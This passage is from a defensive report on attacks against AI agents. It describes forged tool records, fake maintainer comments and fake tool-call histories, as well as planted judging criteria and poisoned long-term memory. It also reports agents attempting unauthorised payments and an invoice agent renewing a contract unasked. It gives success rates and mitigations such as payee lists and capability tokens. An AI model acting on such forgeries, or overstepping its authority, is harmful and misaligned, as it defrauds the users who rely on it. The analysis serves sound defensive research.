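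The forgery's layout mattered much more than its punctuation. Across six models, fake records with a complete structure succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts, while stray fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded in 11.8 to 20.0 percent. This fits the idea that the models recognise a record by its overall shape. It also makes filtering disruptive, since a filter would have to remove many characters that ordinary links and file paths contain.

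*Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the security centre of the IT company FPT IS, argues that the flaw lies outside the model, which correctly reads a structure that someone forged before the text arrived. This is mistaken for JSON, because the tool's structure was intact and any parser would have read it properly. It is closer to the truth for web pages. The web agents in the study did not escape the delimiters in their page summaries, so an attacker could insert real delimiters, and even a careful reader of the summary might have been fooled.

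### A button, a comment and a code review

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on working products. The simplest case involved browser agents, which rarely give the model a page's raw code. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, most give it an annotated outline of the page, with a unique identifier for each button or text box. The model names an identifier, and the agent's program finds the matching element and clicks it.

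On a test shopping site, the researchers posted a product review containing text that imitated an entry in this outline. The fake entry described a "Read More" button but had the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button, which an attacker could predict because the identifiers ran in sequence. When a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of the text, and the program clicked "Buy Now". The program's own table matching identifiers to buttons was correct throughout.

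The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, on Antigravity, and on Nanobrowser, an open-source agent. Antigravity also gives the model each element's position on the screen, so the researchers could forge those coordinates instead. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because its identifiers were random. Zenity Labs adds that Claude in Chrome is always logged in as the user, so a misdirected click can carry the full authority of the user's accounts. In a later run that FPT IS describes, the model recognised the disguised button after placing the order and refused to click "OK", which by then only dismissed the receipt.

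The accounts agent would have a similar problem if its designer made the payment tool accept supplier numbers instead of account numbers. The agent could then pay only accounts on file, but an attacker who is also a registered supplier could forge a record that puts their own supplier number next to Hartmann's name. Because that number is valid, the payment service would pay the attacker.

The next demonstration used GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss bugs in public threads. Anyone can comment, so a careful developer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix recommended by the project's maintainer. With this restriction, the agents that Choi and colleagues tested generally refused commands from ordinary users. The researchers then posted a comment containing text made to look like a second comment, with another user's name and the label "maintainer". The fake comment recommended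 installing a malicious package. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the recommendation to the maintainer and ran the command once the user approved it. The approval dialog could repeat the false attribution.

The attacker's comment contained a command, but it did not need to override anyone's instructions, because the developer had already authorised whatever the maintainer recommended. The attacker only had to forge the maintainer's identity. A defence that searches for text competing with the user's instructions would find little to flag.

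The same method worked on office tools. ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to a mailbox, named a forged sender when a user asked who had written a message. Claude Code, connected to Slack, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator. The mailbox result is the closest published evidence for the accounts agent's case, but the researchers tested only whether the assistants named the wrong sender, and no money was at stake.

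The last demonstration involved forging the agent's own history. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by submitting a pull request, which contains a written description and the changed code. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request and merge it into the project if it looks good. Normally the agent reads the description, then calls another tool to fetch the code and inspects it.

The researchers wrote a description that imitated the record of this second step. It contained a fake tool call and a fake result that showed a harmless correction to the password box on a login page. The model concluded that it already had the code and approved the change. The agent then merged the real code, which added a malicious script to the page. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.

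This is the most worrying of the demonstrations for the accounts agent, because it fakes the check that is supposed to catch other errors. An email could contain an invented look-up of Hartmann's supplier record, with the attacker's account number in it. The model would appear to have followed the rule that account numbers must come from the supplier record, without having looked anything up. Ordinary code can catch this by checking the log that the agent's program keeps of the tools it ran. The payment service can also catch it by comparing the account number with the one in the supplier record. Asking the model whether it has checked the record would not be a reliable test.

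### The vendors' responses

According to FPT IS, the researchers told the vendors about the attacks in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared in July. FPT IS also quotes Choi telling the news site The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, that the shopping attack still worked that summer on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. As of 23 September, The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection*, a page that collects the site's coverage, listed no story about a fix, but on that date it reported Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

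A vendor's statement that its model resists injected commands may not cover forged records. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 resisted almost every injected command in simulated office tasks but still accepted many forgeries, so progress against one attack is weak evidence of progress against the other. A buyer should ask the vendor specifically about forged senders and tool results.

FPT IS says the attack has no entry in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities because it is a weakness in how agents handle data rather than a flaw in one product. An administrator waiting for a CVE notice might therefore never get one. FPT IS reports no known use of the attack outside research.

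### How often models accept a forgery

To measure the weakness without the complications of a whole agent, Choi and colleagues gave six models tool results and asked questions about them. The benchmark has 157 test cases. Of these, 112 use JSON records of emails, calendar events, shared files, GitHub issues and comments, and paper reviews. The other 45 use web-page outlines. Some questions ask for a single value, such as who wrote the first comment, and others depend on the whole result, such as how many events there are. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. These are the success rates with no added defence:

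| Model | JSON records | Web-page outlines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81.2 to 84.8 percent of the JSON questions and at least 97.8 percent of the web questions correctly, so poor reading of these formats alone does not explain why the attacks worked. GPT-5.2 read ordinary web outlines almost perfectly but accepted every forged button.

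The two columns measure somewhat different failures. In the JSON tests, the attacker's quotation marks were correctly escaped, so the attack succeeded only when the model misread valid data. In the web tests, the attacker used the outline's real delimiters. Substitute delimiters also worked on GPT-5.2 in the web tests, but only 20.0 to 53.3 percent of the time. Tool developers could therefore make the web attack harder by escaping outsiders' text, but they could not rely on escaping to stop it.

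FPT IS concludes that choosing a stronger model does not solve the problem, and the JSON results support this: GPT-5.2 did no better than the smaller GPT model, and the other pairs differed by 3 and 12 percentage points. On web pages, however, the larger Claude and Gemini models did much better than the smaller ones. The web figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model faced only 15 distinct attacks. With so few attacks the rates are imprecise; five successes in 15 would be compatible with a true rate between about 12 and 62 percent. The JSON percentages fit a total of 67 attacks, so they are more precise.

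Some of the benchmark's targets also matter little for security. Choi and colleagues define an email's subject line as untrusted, yet include it among the fields an attack tries to forge. An attacker gains nothing by forging a subject line they could have written openly. A false sender or file identifier is a real breach, but the overall rates combine both kinds of forgery.

The six models date from late 2025, and vendors have since released several newer generations. The results show that well-trained models can have this weakness, but a designer who uses a current model needs to measure it again. An attacker can also try more than once. If each forged email had an independent one-in-three chance of succeeding, an attacker who sent five would succeed at least once about 87 percent of the time. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that rejects one forgery may reject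 similar ones for the same reason.

All the tests assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent presents its data. Choi and colleagues recovered it for every product they attacked. For some products, they read open-source code, watched the tool's output or reverse-engineered software running on their own machines. When the vendor's servers assembled the format, the researchers couldn't see it, so they used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to reveal what its developer meant to withhold. They concede that jailbreaks are not guaranteed to work. FPT IS adds that a vendor's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever is easier to jailbreak.

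The accounts agent's format might be harder to obtain if the company designed it in-house and never showed raw tool output to outsiders. But secrecy would offer limited protection, because an attacker doesn't need to get the punctuation right, and even malformed forgeries sometimes succeeded. An attacker who knew only that email records usually contain a sender, a subject and a body could guess much of the layout.

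## Finding false evidence, planted criteria and poisoned memory

An attacker who cannot guess the format of the accounts agent's tool results can still write a false statement in ordinary prose. The agent may correctly recognize that the statement came from an outsider and still be misled, as with the polite email about Hartmann Print's new bank. An attacker can corrupt the evidence behind each decision, the standard the agent applies to that evidence, and anything the agent stores for later, so the designer should check all three to find where the agent could be misled.

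### False facts

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, measured how easily false search results mislead agents. Their program, Potemkin, alters the results of an agent's tool calls before the agent reads them. About half of their more than 11,000 runs tested the effect of false facts. In these runs, agents had to decide whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true. Each search returned ten passages, and the researchers planted false text in one, three or five of them.

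One false claim concerned what New Zealand's 2020 abortion law permits. The planted passage was a dry, two-sentence summary of the law that made the claim look right. It contained no instructions for the agent and did not imitate a tool's format. GPT-4o judged the claim true and reported high confidence.

The researchers' main measure is the drift rate:

DR = P(r ≠ y | r ≠ ⊥)

Here r is the agent's verdict, y is the correct verdict, and ⊥ means the agent declined to give one. The drift rate is the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, excluding abstentions. If an agent considers 100 claims, abstains on 40 and gets 15 of the other 60 wrong, its drift rate is 25 percent. Some of those 15 errors might have occurred anyway, so the rate means little until we compare it with the agent's error rate when it isn't under attack. The drift rate also doesn't penalize abstaining, so an agent that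 nearly always abstained could have a low drift rate and still be useless.

| Model | No attack | 1 in 10 passages poisoned | 3 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
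| All runs | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

A single false passage caused most of the increase in errors, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of what the agent finds. Qwen2.5 raises the average error rate at the lowest level of poisoning, and many of its runs failed for technical reasons. The other four models still averaged an error rate of about 34 percent at that level, roughly four times their ordinary rate.

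All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, with half the passages poisoned. The drift rate was 26.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.1 percent for GPT-5.2, 46.5 percent for Qwen3.5, 48.1 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 52.4 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The mean was 42.5 percent, compared with 58.4 percent for the older group, so the newer models do better but are still often wrong. Each figure is based on fewer than 100 runs. Some of these errors are excusable, since an agent that finds five passages supporting a falsehood and has no other source may have no way to tell that it is false. The retest did not cover the case where only one passage in ten is false, in which errors are harder to excuse.

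False passages written in the flat tone of a news agency produced a drift rate of 54.8 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for an authoritative style full of citations and statistics and 36.9 percent for hedged rumours. Zhan and colleagues had expected the authoritative style to be the most persuasive. A dull notice that Hartmann Print has changed banks may therefore be more dangerous than an urgent one, and a filter that looks for pressure or flattery would miss it.

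The researchers also wrote pairs of claims that differed only in whether the wording was cautious or confident. They report that agents wrongly rejected 14.5 percent of the true claims when they were worded cautiously and 6.8 percent when they were worded confidently. Cautious wording did not noticeably help agents spot false claims. If agents generally distrust cautious wording, an attacker could get one to dismiss a true warning by rewording it cautiously, for instance by saying that Hartmann's mailbox "may" have been compromised. But the evidence is weak, because the percentages are consistent with 10 errors in 69 trials against 5 in 73, and the whole increase came from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

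When the researchers prompted agents to scrutinise tool results, the success rate of false passages fell from 41 to 14 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks they completed also fell, from 83 to 54 percent.

In the other half of the study, the researchers planted fake academic papers that cited one another in loops, to see whether agents would waste their limited tool calls on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false facts best among the newer models but still entered 58 percent of these traps. Testing an agent only on false statements therefore does not show how it handles misleading trails of sources.

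An attacker can often get a passage into a web-searching agent's results by posting it on a forum or another site that anyone can write to. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined agents that run many searches and write a long report. Across 176 questions, sites that anyone can write to made up 17 to 23 percent of the addresses that three open systems retrieved, and 12.1 percent of the citations in commercial systems such as Gemini Deep Research. An attacker cannot know an agent's exact searches in advance, but for many topics the agents keep returning to a small, predictable set of pages.

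*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) also reports that it mattered little where a misleading document appeared in the search results or whether there was more than one. This fits Zhan and colleagues' results. When the researchers had other models check the planted documents, those models consistently classified them as misleading, yet the research agents could still adopt the false conclusions. A model may therefore recognise a bad source when checking it is the only task, but still rely on it during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

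The accounts agent does not search the web. Its designer should think hard before adding a search tool to confirm bank account changes, because an attacker could then support a false email with a false web page. The designer can estimate the agent's exposure to false evidence by running typical tasks, listing every source that influenced the result, and marking those that an outsider could have written.

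### Planted criteria

An attacker can change the standard an agent uses to judge the facts without changing the facts themselves. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) gives the example of a model that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. A spam message includes a notice that only emails with active links now count as spam. The message has no links, so the model, still doing the task its user set, classifies it as legitimate.

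Liu and colleagues define the attack by three conditions. The user's instruction stays the same, the injected text does not directly order a verdict or a new task, and the verdict changes. Their automated version works as follows:

1. The attacker's model reads labelled examples of spam and lists reasons for calling each one spam.
2. Software groups similar reasons together and keeps 20 typical ones.
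3. The attacker's model finds typical reasons that don't apply to the message the attacker wants to send. There are usually some, because few spam messages show every common sign of spam.
4. It writes a passage that presents these reasons as the official rules, checks the message against them step by step, and concludes that the message is legitimate. The attacker adds the passage to the end of the message.

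The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge of the victim's emails. When the researchers derived the criteria from 1,000 invented emails, the attack still flipped 97.9 percent of Gemma-3-27B's originally correct verdicts on real emails.

They compared the method with six attacks that try to replace the user's task. The strongest rival was Topic Attack, a text about twice as long that gradually leads the model towards an injected command. These are the success rates for spam, again as a share of verdicts that were correct without an attack:

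| Model or training method | Defence in the prompt | Criteria attack | Topic Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 92.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Three kinds of warning or reminder | 86.9–94.2% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 96.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Three kinds of warning or reminder | 96.1% | 73.1–94.3% |
| StruQ | – | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | – | 55.3% | 84.8% |

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore commands in the data. They reduced the criteria attack's success rate considerably, but the attack still worked more than half the time on spam. It worked less often on other material. Against SecAlign, it flipped 15.2 percent of verdicts on toxic comments and 22.8 percent on negative film reviews.

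Planted criteria are not always the most effective attack. On Qwen3-4B, Topic Attack succeeded every time on all three tasks, whatever the prompt said. Liu and colleagues describe their criteria attack as stronger overall against the two training methods, SecAlign and StruQ, which is true on average. But across the three tasks, Topic Attack did slightly better against SecAlign, at about 35 percent to 31, and much worse against StruQ, at about 20 percent to 54. Planted criteria are more worrying for how little trace they leave than for their success rates. In another test, the user gave the model an extra instruction, such as to answer in a certain format. Gemma-3-27B followed the format instruction 98 percent of the time under the criteria attack, but less than half the time under the rival attacks. A monitor that checks whether the agent has abandoned its task would therefore catch many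 of the rival attacks but miss most of the verdicts changed by planted criteria.

The tests covered only simple classification by five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed against a leading commercial model with tools. Results also varied among the five models. For instance, gpt-oss-20b was unusually resistant when judging toxic comments.

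The fake step-by-step check resembles the reasoning a model writes for itself, so the model may partly be treating an outsider's text as its own, which would make this attack closer to a forged record. Without the fake reasoning, the planted criteria flipped 59.2 percent of spam verdicts on Qwen3-4B and 45.5 percent on Gemma-3-27B. Those lower figures are better evidence of the criteria's own effect.

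The accounts agent is vulnerable when it makes decisions such as whether an invoice matches an order. An attacker could send an email stating that, under a new procedure, an invoice counts as matched if it quotes a valid order number. The agent would confirm that the number is valid and approve an invoice for twice the agreed price, even though every fact it relied on was true.

Some standards from outsiders are legitimate, however. Hartmann Print can say that its invoices are due in 14 days or that it charges for late payment, and the agent should take this into account. But the paying company decides what it accepts as proof of delivery, not Hartmann Print. Whether a planted rule is "irrelevant" in the sense of judgment integrity therefore depends on who has the authority to set it, and the designer must decide in advance who that is.

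The designer can look for gaps by underlining every word in the agent's instructions that calls for judgment, such as "matching", "suspicious" or "urgent". If the instructions don't define the word, an email can supply a definition. Writing the criteria into the instructions gives the agent something to compare the email with, though it may still use the email's criteria. If a criterion is simple enough, such as the invoice total equalling the order total, ordinary code can apply it instead.

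### Poisoned memory

So far, the accounts agent forgets everything when a task ends. Suppose its designer adds a long-term memory where the agent saves notes about suppliers and the clerk's preferences. At the start of each task, the program searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the context. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents retrieve such notes without checking where they came from.

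An attack on this memory can begin weeks before it does any harm. On Monday the agent reads a document from an outsider and saves a note that Hartmann Print now uses a different account. Three weeks later the clerk asks it to pay Hartmann. The program finds the note, and the agent pays the new account. The agent knew the claim came from an outsider when it first read the document, but the document is no longer in the context, so the claim now looks like the agent's own knowledge.

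Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the process in two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the memory before the attack, and U is what the agent processes on Monday, including the document. W selects what to save, producing the enlarged memory M′. U′ is the clerk's later request, R selects notes from memory, and G generates the agent's response, y. The attacker controls only part of U and never has access to the memory or the later conversation.

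The attack works only if the agent saves the false note, retrieves it later and acts on it. Many systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the new request, so Pulipaka and colleagues had a model rephrase the false notes to resemble requests the user might make, without changing their meaning. To get a note saved, they searched automatically for a reusable passage that gets assistants to treat the note as a fact about the user. This passage works like an injected command, so defences against commands may help when the agent saves the note, but the saved note need not contain a command.

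They tested the first step on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8 percent of the false notes and Kimi K2.6 up to 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 that were meant to cause harmful actions, so the weakness is not inevitable. When an agent retrieved a poisoned note, it took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model.

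*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this last figure applies only after the earlier steps have succeeded and is not the success rate of a whole attack. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved all 15 of those notes and acted on 89 percent of them, fewer than 7 percent of the 200 attempts would succeed. Pulipaka and colleagues also give success rates for whole attacks. When a separate program managed the memory, attacks changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of tests, and caused the intended actions in up to 66 percent of tests on related tasks.

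*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case similar to the accounts agent's, in which an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as the user's preference and forward every later invoice too.

Their benchmark, published in November 2026, places a malicious text in one tool result and then lets the agent continue with ordinary tasks. It contains 155 task sequences and covers five memory systems, which store information as separate facts, linked notes, graphs or in other forms. All five systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When the researchers adapted the text to a particular memory system, the attack's success rose by roughly 2 to 31 percent.

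Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a false memory can last. It persists if the agent keeps retrieving the original note, and it propagates if the agent acts on the note and then saves a record of what it did, which creates a new note with the same falsehood. For example, the accounts agent might pay the wrong account and save the payment as a normal one for Hartmann. If an administrator later deleted the original note, this second one would remain. Memory systems also rewrite and shorten what they store, so searching for the attacker's exact words may find nothing.

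They also measure success in two ways that a buyer should distinguish. "Behavioral reach" is the share of test sequences in which the attack works at least once after the session that introduced it. Task-level reach is the share of all later tasks in which it works. If an attack redirects one of ten later payments in every sequence, behavioral reach is 100 percent and task-level reach is 10 percent.

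### What agents do with a wrong memory

Agents also handle wrong notes badly when the error is an honest mistake. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents advice that looked like a lesson from past experience. Some of it was helpful, but some was plausible and wrong for the task, such as a recommendation to use a real button that led to the wrong place. The study measures only what happens after the advice is retrieved, not whether an attacker could get it into memory.

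On 77 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, the five models followed the wrong advice at the first step in 63 to 72 percent of cases. Stronger models were not noticeably less likely to follow it, and their success rates fell further. On tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate fell from 49.0 percent without the advice to 23.5 percent with it. The rate for Gemma-4-E4B, a much weaker model, fell only from 23.4 to 21.3 percent, partly because a weaker model would have failed more of the tasks anyway. The drop on these tasks was statistically clear only for the two strongest models. The researchers had picked the 77 tasks because memory affected them, so they built another 231 tasks without that selection. On those, wrong advice that stayed in view reduced success by between 9.5 and 26.0 percentage points, and the stronger models again had the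 largest drops.

The agents rarely recovered once wrong advice had diverted them. For the two Qwen models on WebArena, only 7 to 15 percent of diverted runs returned to the path the agent would have taken without the advice. Qwen3.5-27B did significantly worse when it saw the advice at every step than when it saw it only once.

Moving the advice from the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, to the bottom of each web page changed the damage by no more than half a percentage point. The agents evidently gave the advice no less weight when it came from a less authoritative place. Designers should not assume that advice will do less harm just because the program presents it as data.

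A "verify before acting" warning reduced the harm from wrong advice by 17.2 points on Qwen3.5-27B, but also the benefit of good advice by 11.0 points. As with the warning in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the agent became less trusting in general without becoming much better at telling good information from bad. Chen and colleagues had more success with a rule that the agent first tries each task without memory and uses memory only if that attempt fails. When the advice was helpful, this worked at least as well as always showing it to the agent. But the rule depends on knowing that the attempt failed, and a payment to a thief's account would appear to have succeeded until Hartmann complained.

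### Limiting what enters memory

The context of a single task is also a kind of memory, and the same harm can occur there on a smaller scale. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that injected commands succeeded most often when they arrived early. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, a command in the first tool result succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent in the second and 5.9 percent in the third. They attribute this to the agent rereading the command at every later step. The difference may also arise partly because a late command leaves the agent fewer steps in which to carry it out.

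Their system, AgentSys, keeps raw tool results out of the main agent's context. For the accounts agent, it would work like this:

1. Before reading an email, the main agent declares which fields it wants and their types, for example an invoice number as text and an amount as a number.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the email and fills in the fields. It doesn't see the clerk's request or the main agent's history.
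3. Ordinary code checks that the worker has returned a readable data object. Only this object enters the main agent's context, and the program discards everything else the worker read.
4. If the worker wants to call a tool that changes something, such as sending a message, another model first compares the call with the clerk's request. This model sees the request and a list of calls, but not the email. If it refuses, the system removes text that looks like instructions from the email and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

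On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, this defence reduced the success rate of injected commands from 30.66 to 0.78 percent with GPT-4o mini. The agent completed 64.36 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.54 percent without the defence. Most of the protection came from keeping the raw results out of the main context. Without the check or the removal of instructions, attacks succeeded 2.19 percent of the time, but the agent completed only 56.10 percent of ordinary tasks.

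These are good results against commands, but the test barely measures protection against false statements. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still contain whatever the attacker wrote. If the main agent asks for the supplier's bank account number and the attacker has planted their own, the worker will copy it and the object will still be valid.

The accounts agent should take account numbers only from the supplier record, so the designer can leave the account number out of the declared fields for emails. A false number would then have no field of its own in what the main agent receives, although an attacker might still try to put it in a text field such as the invoice number. Requiring invoice numbers to be short and to follow a fixed pattern would largely prevent this.

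AgentSys does not cover notes that an agent keeps between tasks, but a designer can treat those in a similar way. The program could allow only certain kinds of note, store each one with its source, and refuse to save anything about bank accounts, since that information belongs in the supplier record. To check an existing memory, the designer can plant a harmless false fact in a test email, run several unrelated tasks, then look for every note that contains the fact in any wording.

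### How common these attacks are

Counts of prompt injection in real use mostly cover commands. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, 99 percent tried to replace the model's task, but some of these also tried to create a false belief. About 1,500 tried to improve a reputation, for instance by telling AI systems to recommend a product, give only a positive review or cite the page as the authority on its subject. Another 13 tried to extract data. Attempts to influence what AI systems report were therefore far more common than attempts to steal data, at least among attacks that used a recognisable command.

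These texts also tend to stay in place. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and 66 percent of those pages already contained an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

Job applications give a better idea of how often people plant information without commands. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 resumes from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software can extract from a PDF but a human reader can't see, such as white text on a white background. Their detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of these, the hidden text contained no instructions. It usually listed skills, and sometimes work experience or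 requirements copied from the job advertisement.

The researchers call 1 percent a conservative lower bound, but the true rate could be lower. They estimate that about 14 percent of the flagged resumes were false alarms, which would reduce the number of real cases to roughly 1,750. The rate could also be several times higher. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 resumes that their methods had passed as clean, but a sample of that size is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent.

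Some of this hidden text may not count as prompt injection. The rate was already between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from 2019 to 2023, largely before companies used language models to screen applicants, because hidden keywords also work on older search software. It rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025 in the dataset that covers the whole period. The hidden text is not necessarily false either, since some applicants may have listed skills they really have. The study is strong evidence that ordinary people try to influence automated decisions with planted information, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether any of it helped someone get a job.

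General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on these resumes. In a test with 100 manipulated resumes among 10,000, PromptArmor found 7 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms were correct because it flagged nearly every resume. A hidden list of programming languages reads just like an honest one, so a detector that sees only the text has little evidence to tell them apart.

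Zhang and colleagues' two detectors also use the appearance of the page. The first, which produced their count, uses fixed rules to find text that is tiny, nearly the same colour as its background or otherwise invisible. A language model then judges whether someone hid the text to manipulate the screening. This takes a little over a second per file and costs about a hundredth of a cent. The second detector uses a model to compare the extracted text with images of the pages, which takes about 25 seconds and costs a little over a cent per file. The accounts agent's designer could run either kind of check on PDF invoices and hold back any that contain hidden text, but neither would catch a false account number printed in plain view.

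## Setting permissions and approvals, and what they leave open

Even a careful search will miss some of the ways to mislead the accounts agent, so the designer should also limit what the agent can do when it is wrong. Permissions can do this because the payment service enforces them regardless of what the agent believes. For the same reason, they can't stop a payment that the rules allow but the facts don't justify.

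### Who, which action, which resource

Access control checks each request against rules about who may take which action on which resource. When the accounts agent pays an invoice, the request comes from the agent's own login, the action is a payment, and the resource is the company's bank account. The payment service finds a rule that allows this combination and sends the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authorisation, which decides whether a request is allowed, from authentication, which only establishes who is making it. An authenticated agent may therefore still lack permission to take a particular action.

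In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The accounts agent needs to read the supplier mailbox and look up supplier records, but it doesn't need to read the chief executive's mailbox or edit the records. Least privilege works best with complete mediation, which means checking every attempt to use a permission when it happens, instead of checking once and then trusting the program.

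Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in a 1988 article and suggested in its subtitle that the problem might be why "capabilities" were invented. A capability is an unforgeable token that grants a specific permission, and a program that uses capabilities acts for someone only if they supply the right token. A stranger's email contains no token for the company's bank account, so an injected command to pay would fail. The lie about Hartmann Print's new bank would still work if the clerk's token covered invoices in general, because the clerk did ask the agent to pay Hartmann. A token limited to one account would prevent payment to the false account, but only if whoever issued the token chose the right one.

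Ordinary access rules don't check why the agent is paying or where the account number came from. In their formal framework for agent security, Siu and colleagues point out that the same command to delete a file can be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on whose instruction led to it. Telling the two apart requires knowing which inputs caused the action, where they came from and what objective the action served. The framework defines a function for each of these, but perfect versions may not exist, because software would have to infer the answers from the workings of the model. Even a perfect trace of the agent's instructions would miss the false account number, because the instruction to pay Hartmann came from the clerk and only the account number came from a stranger.

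### What the limits are worth

The 5,000-euro ceiling applies to each payment, so on its own it doesn't limit the total loss. An agent that believes a false account number can use it again for the next invoice, and an attacker can split a large sum into several small ones. If the payment service also stops after 20 payments a day, the company can lose at most 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 euros a day, whatever the agent believes. Over five working days, the loss could still reach 500,000 euros if nobody notices.

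A list of approved payees, in this case the accounts in the supplier record, removes most of that exposure:

| Rules the payment service enforces | Most a stranger can receive in a day | Most a dishonest registered supplier can receive in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 euros per payment | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| The ceiling and 20 payments a day | 100,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| The ceiling, the daily limit and the payee list | Nothing | 100,000 euros |

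The agent can still make a wrong payment to an approved payee. It might pay Hartmann twice for the same job, or pay 4,800 euros for work that cost 480. An attacker could also delay payment of real invoices, without receiving any money, by sending fake ones in the names of approved suppliers until the agent has used up its 20 payments.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a similar failure with no attacker. An invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

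The payee list also doesn't stop the agent from making a bad recommendation. The agent can tell the clerk that Hartmann has changed banks without making a payment call, so the payment service has nothing to check. The clerk may then put the thief's account into the supplier record, and the next payment will pass every test in the table.

The list is therefore only as reliable as the procedure for changing it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. A clerk who copies an account number from the agent's summary into the supplier record violates this requirement without changing the agent's software.

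### Why permissions are still worth having

A rule in the payment service works the same way whether the model followed an injected command, misread a forged record, believed a lie or made a mistake, so the designer doesn't have to predict the attack. Mellafe Zuvic extends the point to a model that someone sabotaged before the company installed it. If that model tries to pay an account that isn't on the list, the service still blocks the payment. The rule also stays in force when a vendor replaces the model with a new version.

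Mellafe Zuvic's system, ScopeGate, applies such rules between the model and its tools. In a simulated payment service, two models read a message that imitated business email fraud. Both tried to make the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked it every time. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models cases in which an action such as a payment lacked valid proof of approval. Nemotron 3 Super requested the action anyway in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 percent. The tool checked the proof itself and carried out none of the requested actions.

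The perfect scores are unsurprising, since a program that rejects invalid approvals will reject them however many requests a model makes. The request rates are more informative because they show how often the models would have acted wrongly without the check. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic cites, cheaper models attempted unauthorised actions 60.3 percent of the time on average and flagship models 18.9 percent, though some flagship models did much worse than that. A company that uses a cheap model to process thousands of invoices may therefore need firm permissions most.

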